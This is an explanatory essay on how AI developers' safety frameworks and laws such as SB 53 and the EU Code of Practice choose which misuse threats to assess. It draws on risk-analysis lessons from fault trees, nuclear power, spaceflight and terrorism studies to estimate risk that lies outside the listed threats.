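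Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and exploratory ones for misalignment. Google DeepMind was the only company SaferAI found that covered all four of the main areas it looked for. Research and information shared between companies inform the levels. However, SaferAI found little explanation of what Google DeepMind had excluded and no process for finding new areas of risk before release.

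Version 3.0 also changed how Google DeepMind defines its CBRN level. The previous version named particular kinds of help a model might give, while the new one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". The company can update the scenarios without rewriting the level, but it could now miss a method that resembles none of them, even though CBRN is on the list.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological risk. The company then works out which scenarios could lead to each outcome and which AI capabilities those scenarios would require. This resembles listing harms instead of methods, but it is more restrictive. One of the outcomes, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, describes a type of attack as much as a harm. Meta's outcomes cover unforeseen methods only within the listed fields, while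 an outcome defined only by a number of deaths would cover them in any field.

To extend the list, Meta holds the periodic expert workshops mentioned earlier and can add "entirely new risk domains". SaferAI gave Meta the highest score of the twelve for this, but noted that it does not say how often the workshops take place. SaferAI also thought Meta might bring new risks into its assessments too late, because it does so only once a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end.

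| Developer | On the list | How the list changes | A threat that fits no category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five criteria, all of them required | May become a Research Category once somebody has identified it |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | The board approves changes, and a changelog records them | May enter a Risk Report if it meets Anthropic's criteria |
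| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Research and industry information inform the levels | No process for finding it before release |
| Meta (Frontier AI Framework) | Catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological risk | Threat modelling with experts | Workshops may add a new area |

### How threats leave the list

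In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, a category in its 2023 draft, from the list of threats it assesses. According to Fortune (2025), it chose instead to address the problem through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring models after release. Persuasion therefore no longer had a threshold that could delay a release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies had access to much the same public research on persuasion, so evidence alone does not seem to determine which threats a company lists.

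Developers sometimes remove a threat from their lists because they have learned more about it. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it concluded that the levels of this ability it first considered did not justify those safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for both decisions, so outsiders can judge them. The 2026 version of the policy narrowed the list further, naming only chemical and biological weapons where the 2025 versions had thresholds for CBRN weapons.

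Developers can also exclude a threat for lack of evidence. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes radiological and nuclear risks and autonomous replication. SaferAI quotes Cohere as saying that studies of these risks have limited methodological maturity and often lack clear threat models. That may be a fair description of the studies, but applied generally, this reason would exclude every unforeseen method, because nobody has studied those methods yet.

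Several frameworks also judge a threat by comparison with what is already available. OpenAI requires a danger to be novel, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Google DeepMind compares its levels with widely available models. Developers that do this are estimating marginal risk, the difference their own model makes relative to some baseline. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a mass-casualty attack by method D is 1% a year, and developers ignore any model that adds less than half a percentage point to the current level. If five models in succession each add 0.4 points, none counts as a significant threat, but the chance rises to 3% a year.

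Ziosi and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, and add that companies use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or competitors' models. In 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune reported. Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk, but promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

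### Laws that name methods and laws that name harms

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

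SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only the categories it lists, which leaves a significant gap. Suppose a person uses an AI model to plan a mass killing without a CBRN weapon and directs the model at each step. The definition excludes this risk, even if hundreds of people could die, because its provision on murder applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It excludes a cyberattack under close human direction for the same reason. Other laws still apply to the attacker, but SB 53 does not require the developer to address such an attack in its framework.

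New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 defines "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by serious crimes that an AI model commits without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

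The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of risks more open. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose broad definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories must assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify any further systemic risks from their model, and develop scenarios for each risk they identify. Ziosi and colleagues note that the code asks developers to consider a model's tendencies, tools, access and context of use, as well as its capabilities. The code's provisions on model evaluation also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

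Under the EU's code, method D is therefore a candidate for assessment as soon as somebody thinks of it, whoever directs the model. However, the developer runs the process for identifying risks and decides which risks it has found. A regulator can easily check whether the developer assessed the four specified risks, but it is much harder to check whether the developer looked hard enough for other risks.

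The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released drafts of its guidance on AI misuse, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and January 2025. The guidance's first objective is to anticipate misuse by describing who might misuse a model, how, and with what effect. It covers chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks in the most detail, but also addresses other serious threats to public safety and national security. Because the guidance is voluntary, a developer faces no penalty for assessing only the threats it covers in detail.

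| Rule | Level of harm | What it names | Method D, directed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; loss of control | Outside the definition |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons; serious crimes by unsupervised AI | Outside the definition |
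| EU Code of Practice | Serious effects at the scale of society, with no fixed number | Four specified risks, plus a duty to identify others | Covered if the developer identifies it |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Serious harm to public safety or national security | Detailed guidance on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Covered, but voluntary |

Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The rule defines a harm without specifying its cause, so it covers newly discovered types of failure as well as known ones. Regulators can use it because engineers have long experience of aircraft failures and can estimate the probabilities. For AI misuse, a limit on expected deaths from any cause would also cover unlisted threats, but nobody could yet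 show that a model met it, because the calculation would have to include those threats.

Closed definitions are easier to enforce because a company can know in advance what the law requires. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the wording of categories and thresholds to reduce their obligations, and that general-purpose models are hard to classify. An open definition is harder to evade by relabelling a threat, though a company can still evade it by putting little effort into looking for threats.

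The laws have also led some developers to write a second list of threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, has a section on identifying systemic risks and sets risk tiers for the same four areas as the EU's code. One of these is harmful manipulation, a threat that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise handles the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that includes existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Readers may therefore need more than one document to find out which threats a company assesses.

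### What two independent reviews found

For its review, SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 0% for a practice that a framework does not mention to 100% for an exemplary one. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

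Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Scores for risk identification ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, so SaferAI concludes that most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

Copying one another would not help companies much with unknown risks, because none scored above 10% for committing to look for them before release, and nine scored 0%. The table gives the scores most relevant to the choice of threats.

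| What SaferAI looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the main known risks | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Search for unknown risks before release | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Models of how risks lead to harm | 29% | 18% | 13% | 41% | 41% |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | 5% | 10% | 10% | 63% | 63% |

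SaferAI also wanted companies to explain why their effort to map "all possible risk pathways" was adequate. As the previous section explains, nobody can show that such a map is complete, but a company can describe how it searched and whom it consulted. SaferAI scored this requirement together with several others, including the publication of risk models for every area. Meta and xAI scored highest on the combined criterion, at 50%, and Microsoft scored 0%. It is unclear from these scores how much of the shortfall comes from the missing justification.

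Weak provision for unknown risks explains little of the low overall scores. SaferAI gives the search for such risks before release 5% of the total weight and monitoring for new risks after release another 1.25%, so a framework with no provision for unlisted threats could still score almost 94%. The overall score measures risk management in general and is a poor guide to how well a company would cope with an unforeseen method.

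The scores also measure what companies promise in their frameworks. SaferAI acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it promises, and that it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether the process is good. It also discloses that it helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Its assessment of Anthropic uses the May 2025 policy, which predates the requirement to state criteria for choosing threats. Rankings also depend on the scorecard's criteria. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counts safety research and other work outside the frameworks.

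In the other review, Ziosi and colleagues examined the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: experts disagree, AI does not fit established methods, or organisations fail to apply existing methods. They give no scores, and no count to support their finding, mentioned earlier, that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios. That finding appears in a passage on how developers document the intended uses of their systems. It is weaker evidence about any particular company than SaferAI's scores, but it concerns what organisations do, which SaferAI did not assess.

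They attribute the failure to consider foreseeable misuse mainly to organisations not applying knowledge they already have. They count identifying unknown risks among the problems where AI does not fit established methods. If they are right, pressure from regulators could get companies to list the known scenarios fairly soon, but finding unknown ones will also require better techniques.

### Whether a short list is a good idea

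A short list saves staff time, which is scarce even at a large developer. Each category needs threat models, tests, people who can interpret the results, and safeguards. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. A longer list would also push teams toward superficial tests, which could easily reveal less than a smaller number of good ones.

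Naming specific threats also makes companies easier to hold to account. When OpenAI removed persuasion, journalists reported it within a day, because a named category had disappeared from a published document. If a company makes only a general promise to watch for emerging threats, outsiders have much more difficulty telling whether it has stopped watching. SB 53 gives companies a financial reason to be precise, since they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. But the fines also give companies a reason to leave difficult threats out of those frameworks.

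The main argument against short lists is that companies commit staff time to the listed threats, so an employee who worries about an unlisted one has to ask for time that colleagues have already committed. This matters more because the lists do not reliably contain the largest threats. The criteria for listing a threat include how measurable it is, how well researchers have studied it and whether competitors' models pose it too, none of which measures how large it is. SaferAI found that no company publishes probability and severity scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders cannot check whether the most important ones are on the list.

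The arguments for a short list are convincing for thresholds, which need good tests and clear consequences, but much less convincing as reasons not to look for other threats. Developers can search for threats without setting a threshold for everything they might find, and OpenAI's 2023 draft combined a short list with a workstream for new categories. A commitment to search can also be specific. In its criteria, SaferAI asks companies to state how much time, money and access to the model the searchers have, and what expertise they bring. An auditor could check all of this without knowing what the search ought to find.

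Companies also have to add the findings to the list, and their frameworks are just as weak on this. No company scored above 10% for committing to update its risk models with what red-teamers discover. A tester who found method D by chance could report it, but most of these companies have no published rule that would require anyone to assess it.

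## How much risk lies outside the list

Neglecting the search for new threats would do little harm if those threats added little to the total risk. Nobody has measured this for AI misuse. The best evidence comes from older fields, where psychologists tested whether people notice gaps in a list, and engineers compared early risk estimates with what they learned later.

### Why omissions go unnoticed

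Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied incomplete lists using the example of a car that fails to start. Their fault tree had seven branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and "all other problems". One group of students saw the whole tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they could see. The researchers told them that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

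People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those from a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
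| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and to "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, the removed branches accounted for 39 percentage points, and the students moved only about 6 of them to "all other problems". The rest went to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 16 of 38 points. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. On these figures the mechanics did noticeably better, though they still gave "all other problems" less than half the total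 in the last column, and the groups were small.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This is worse for risk assessors, because the missing branches lowered the estimated total as well as distorting the shares.

The shares treated as correct in this experiment come from other people's judgements, not from repair records. If the students with the full tree overrated some branches because they saw them in print, the other students were less wrong than they appear in the table. Either way, two groups with the same knowledge gave very different answers because their diagrams differed.

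One explanation, from Slovic and colleagues, is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was ambiguity, where people are unsure which branch a fault belongs to and may put a missing branch's faults under a visible one. The other was credibility, where people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. They varied a cover story to change the tree's credibility, and separately examined how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can add to it.

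Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest instead that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they are given, then adjust too little. If so, an assessor given three methods and an "other" category starts with 25% for "other", and one given nine methods and "other" starts with 10%, regardless of what either list leaves out.

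The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If availability is the main problem, assessors should try to think of missing methods before they estimate anything. If they start from equal shares, dividing the same risk in several ways and comparing the answers would help more. Spelling out what "other" might contain usually raises the probability people give it, but so does describing a listed method in more detail, so a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

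### What nuclear regulators do about missing risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this problem "completeness uncertainty", which covers contributors to risk that are missing from a probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study introduced. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) treats omissions that analysts know about differently from those they don't.

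Analysts may knowingly omit earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, from a risk model. Sometimes they think the contribution is negligible, and sometimes nobody agrees on how to model it, as with ageing equipment or organisational failings. Drouin and colleagues ask them either to add the missing part or to carry out a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that the contribution would still be small. In an invented example, assessors leave method E out of their model. Using the highest number of attempts and the highest chance of success that any expert will defend, they estimate its risk at 0.01% a year. If the developer's limit is 2%, they can reasonably leave E out.

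AI developers could make pessimistic estimates of many of the risks they leave out. Cohere, for instance, could do this for the radiological and nuclear risks it excludes, even without mature studies of them.

Analysts cannot make pessimistic assumptions about a method they have not foreseen, so the guidance relies on safety margins, keeping the calculated risk well below the limit. Drouin and colleagues also recommend a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that operators can find and fix what the analysts missed. To set a large enough margin, analysts need some idea of how much risk past assessments have missed.

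### Early estimates compared with later knowledge

In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) tried to estimate how much risk lies outside the list, using about 60 years of records from spaceflight, nuclear power and other engineering. They counted dangers that people knew about but underrated together with dangers nobody had thought of, so their ratios measure more than omissions from a list.

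For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from work by Hamlin and colleagues, who had used one of the programme's last risk models to calculate the risk of losing the crew on each earlier flight. That model included what engineers had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, whereas predictions made without this hindsight had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found, and before the 87th it was about three times.

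Both figures come from comparing one model with another, so the "actual" risk is also an estimate. Changes after the Challenger accident cut that risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the external tank's insulating foam, after which more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80%. Nobody had intended to change the vehicle's safety, and a new list of the known dangers would not have revealed the increase.

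Rockets have failed often enough for analysts to count failures directly. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launch attempts worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues fitted one curve to the rapid fall in failures early in a launcher's life and another to the slow decline that followed. The slow curve, extended back to the first launch, represents the known risk. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, the early curve starts at 72% and the slow curve at 7.3%, a ratio of about 10. The calculation treats risk as "unknown" if it roughly disappeared after the first failures, which would include ordinary faults in a new launcher.

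| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz, first launches | About 10 | New design, extreme time pressure |
| Atlas, first launches | About 3 | New design, moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta, first launches | About 1 | Built from the earlier Thor rocket, with unreliable parts replaced |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 | New technology, significant time pressure |
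| Space Shuttle, before flight 87 | About 3 | After the changes that followed Challenger |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Compared with the Reactor Safety Study's prediction |

Delta's ratio is low because its designers replaced the components that had caused another rocket, Thor, to fail. Thor failed in five of its ten launches in its first year.

The reactor figure is based on three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one in 20,000. Two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives the higher ratio of 10. The excess is hard to attribute to chance, even with only three accidents. If the prediction had been right and accidents occurred independently, the probability of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years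 would have been about 4%.

It is less clear that missing scenarios explain the difference. The study concerned American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a problem the study had left out. But the danger at Three Mile Island was on the study's list, so the accident could equally mean that the study's probabilities were too low.

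### A formula for unknown causes

Two of the same analysts later worked out how to include unknown causes in the calculation itself. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, begin with three probabilities:

- P_K, the probability that the system fails from a known cause
- P_U, the probability that it fails from an unknown cause
- P_T, the total probability that it fails from any cause.

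The system survives only if it avoids both kinds of failure. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probabilities of avoiding them multiply:

1 − P_T = (1 − P_K) × (1 − P_U)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and rearranging gives the total:

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

The last term prevents double counting when both kinds of cause occur. Solving for the unknown part gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

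They also define a completeness factor, the share of the total that the analysis has found:

C = P_K / P_T

In their example, the known causes have an average probability of 0.1 and the total averages 0.3. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli get 0.23 because they use a range of values for each quantity and run 10,000 simulated trials.

The formula cannot give the total, P_T, which has to come from outside the analysis, usually from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so an engineer can doubt a calculated risk of one in 5,000 for a new design without knowing what will go wrong. Slovic and colleagues give a comparable figure for dams, about 1 in 300 of which fails when the reservoir is first filled. Everett and Dezfuli use Bayes' theorem and an estimate of C to combine such a prior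 belief about the total with the analysts' result. In their example, C averages 0.3, which they describe as roughly right for a new system built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle. The final estimate of the total is 0.32. Someone who looked only at the known causes would have approved the system with great confidence, but the corrected estimate suggests that the risk is probably unacceptable.

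Suppose, for illustration, that assessors add up the risks of their listed scenarios and get a 1% annual chance of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. Dividing that figure by C, the share of total risk that the list covers, gives the annual risk from all scenarios, which is higher the smaller C is.

| Completeness factor C (invented) | Risk from listed scenarios | Total risk | Risk from unlisted scenarios |
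|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 4.04% |

Between C = 0.8 and C = 0.2 the total rises fourfold, although the assessors have learned nothing about any attack.

In their guidelines, Benjamin and colleagues state the unknown risk as a multiple m of the known risk, so C = 1 / (1 + m).

| Condition of the system | Unknown risk as a multiple of known risk | Implied C |
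|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelling off | 0 | 1 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 | 0.5 |
| New, under moderate time pressure, or under significant pressure with safety first | About 2 | 0.33 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 0.2 |
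| Extreme time pressure, safety clearly secondary, technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 | 0.1 |

These values depend partly on judgement. The second row is based on Delta, whose record would justify a multiple of zero. Someone who applied the guidelines literally to a frontier AI model might choose the fourth row, since developers are building new technology while racing competitors, and that would raise the invented 1% to 5%.

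Asking experts for C directly runs into the same problem as the fault trees. Students who saw the first pruned tree gave 14% to "all other problems", which implies a C of 0.86, when the correct figure was 0.53. Experts could give a range for C instead, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when experimenters ask for limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fall outside them.

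### Extrapolating from the severity of past attacks

Analysts can also estimate the total risk from the death tolls of past attacks alone, ignoring the methods used. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard did this in a 2013 paper, *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*. Using a worldwide database of terrorist attacks since 1968, they estimated that there had been an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack killing as many people as the attacks of September 11, 2001.

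The calculation has two parts. First they fitted curves to the deadliest attacks in the database, to estimate the probability q that any one attack reaches a given death toll. For n attacks, the probability of at least one that large is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

They fitted several kinds of curve to the data, then repeated the fitting on many resampled versions to see how much the result depended on particular attacks.

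This approach is appealing because nobody has to imagine the method of attack. Clauset and Woodard found that their result held when they used only data through 1998, three years before the September 11 attacks. An analyst in 1998 could therefore have seen that an attack on this scale was far from impossible, without having thought of hijackers flying airliners into buildings. A list of scenarios written that year could easily have left it out.

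The calculation depends on strong assumptions. It treats attacks as independent, though one group may carry out several and others may copy them, and it assumes that the distribution of deaths does not change over time. The journal published the paper alongside comments from other statisticians. The choice of curve is an obvious point to question, because very few attacks are large enough to test it. The invented figures below come from two curves that agree for all attacks with up to 100 deaths.

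| Death toll of at least | Attacks expected, curve 1 (invented) | Attacks expected, curve 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

Both curves fit a record with one attack that killed more than 1,000 people, but the chance of at least one attack killing more than 10,000 is about 6% on the first curve and 1.6% on the second.

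For AI misuse, the hardest assumption to accept is that the distribution stays the same. Almost all of the attacks in such a database happened before capable AI models existed, and the question is whether those models make large attacks easier. Extrapolation gives a useful baseline for the risk without AI, but it can't show how much risk AI adds. Testers also can't use it to decide what to test, because it doesn't identify attack methods.

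### What the quantitative models of AI misuse count

Models that quantify AI misuse risk mostly start from a list. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine risk models, each for one kind of cyberattack. Each model breaks the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts linked these factors to AI benchmark scores. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

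In the notation of Everett and Dezfuli, the nine models estimate parts of P_K. The simulation's range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the nine kinds of attack, but not the possibility of a tenth. Using language models as experts is unlikely to account for missing kinds, because they answer questions about scenarios that somebody has already chosen. The total in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has the same limit. It is complete only if the representative scenarios stand in for all the others, or if somebody scales the result up.

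The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an outcome rather than specific attack methods. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already done so in 2025.

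This question covers every route to such an epidemic, including routes nobody has described, so the answer is closer to P_T for that one category. But the experts had to base their answers on the scenarios they could think of. If they behaved like the students and mechanics, they gave too little weight to the scenarios they didn't think of. A follow-up could test this by giving half of the experts a list of scenarios before they answer and the other half only the outcome. It would have to keep any sensitive scenarios private.

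### Whether a correction factor carries over from accidents

The engineers' factors range from 1 to 10, and choosing among them depends on a record of failures. This is the first obstacle to multiplying every estimate of AI misuse by one of those factors, such as five. The Shuttle ratios drew on the loss of two crews, and the reactor ratio on three core melts. Mass-casualty attacks with AI have no comparable record of early estimates and later disasters, so nobody can say which row of the guidelines fits.

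The ratios fell because operators in all the launch programmes found the cause of each failure and removed it. The probability of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights. Misuse offers fewer chances to learn in this way. Waiting for a mass-casualty attack in order to learn from it is unacceptable, and the details of attempts that developers block often remain private. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker who finds one method closed may look for another. Each new model can also bring new abilities, which makes experience with the last one less useful. The Shuttle's foam shows how much a single change can matter, even in a programme that studied its failures closely.

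Safeguards make a fixed factor even less suitable. Benjamin and colleagues used a ratio because measures against a known danger often reduce unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. They add that a measure reduces unknown dangers only if it is general enough. In the earlier example with methods A to D, the safeguards worked only against the listed methods, so C fell from 0.67 to 0.17. A developer who measured C before adding safeguards and kept using that value afterwards would estimate the remaining total at 12 deaths a year instead of 48.

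The correction can also be downward. Everett and Dezfuli allow for values of C above 1, in case the analysts have overestimated the known causes. That could happen with misuse, because dramatic dangers are easy to recall. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Assessors who exaggerate a vivid listed method and omit an obscure one could arrive at roughly the right total by accident, but they would still test for the wrong things.

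For less severe misuse, such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime, developers could measure completeness instead of borrowing a figure. They would need a dated version of the threat list, of the kind Ziosi and colleagues want risk registers to preserve, and a record of the incidents that followed. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the next year's 50 incidents fit the list, but the other 10 cause 60% of the damage. Completeness is then 0.8 by number of incidents but 0.4 by damage, and the damage figure is the one that matters for risk. Developers could repeat the measurement each year to see whether their lists are improving. They would learn little about the rarest and deadliest attacks, which might not appear in the record for decades, but a developer whose lists regularly miss common kinds of misuse has little reason to trust its list of catastrophic ones.

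Until better data exist, a developer can work out the value of C at which the decision would change, instead of estimating C itself. This threshold is the risk from listed scenarios divided by the limit. If the listed scenarios add up to 1% a year and the limit is 2%, release is acceptable only if C is at least 0.5, so the list must contain at least half of the risk. If they add up to 0.1%, the list needs to contain only a twentieth. Assessors may find it much easier to agree on whether C exceeds a twentieth than on its exact value. In the example with methods A to D, the assessors counted 8 expected deaths against a limit of 10, so their approval depended on the list containing at least four-fifths of the remaining risk. The lists for all the new systems in the engineers' guidelines contained far less than that.

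## Attackers who choose among methods

The engineers' correction factors come from accidents. Strengthening a reactor's valves does not make its pipes more likely to burst, but attackers respond to defences, so the likelihood of each attack method depends on how well people have defended against the others.

In an accident model, analysts give each scenario a probability pᵢ and a damage xᵢ, and a safeguard that reduces x₁ leaves p₂ and p₃ as they were. With a deliberate attacker, each probability depends on all the damages at once:

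pᵢ = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_N, x_unlisted)

Here f is how attackers choose among methods, and x_unlisted is the damage they could do with methods missing from the list. A safeguard against a listed method can therefore make attackers more likely to use an unlisted one, and the assessors have no entry where that increase would appear.

Economists have measured this kind of substitution in ordinary terrorism. In a 1993 paper, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined what happened after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, became more common. Attacks on US embassies fell after the government fortified them, while assassinations rose. These results show that attackers switch between known methods, but they don't show that attackers invent new ones.

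### The dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

Risk analysts argued about this problem at length after a 2004 US presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk. DHS analysts used an event tree whose branches ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the consequences. Experts supplied the probabilities along the branches, and computer models estimated the harm. The analysts treated a terrorist's choice as a chance event, like the weather.

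The National Research Council reviewed the method at DHS's request and published its report in 2008. The committee concluded that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It argued that the experts' probabilities were based on past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see. It also objected to how the assessment handled repeated attacks, because all of the assessment's assumptions would change after a first attack. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

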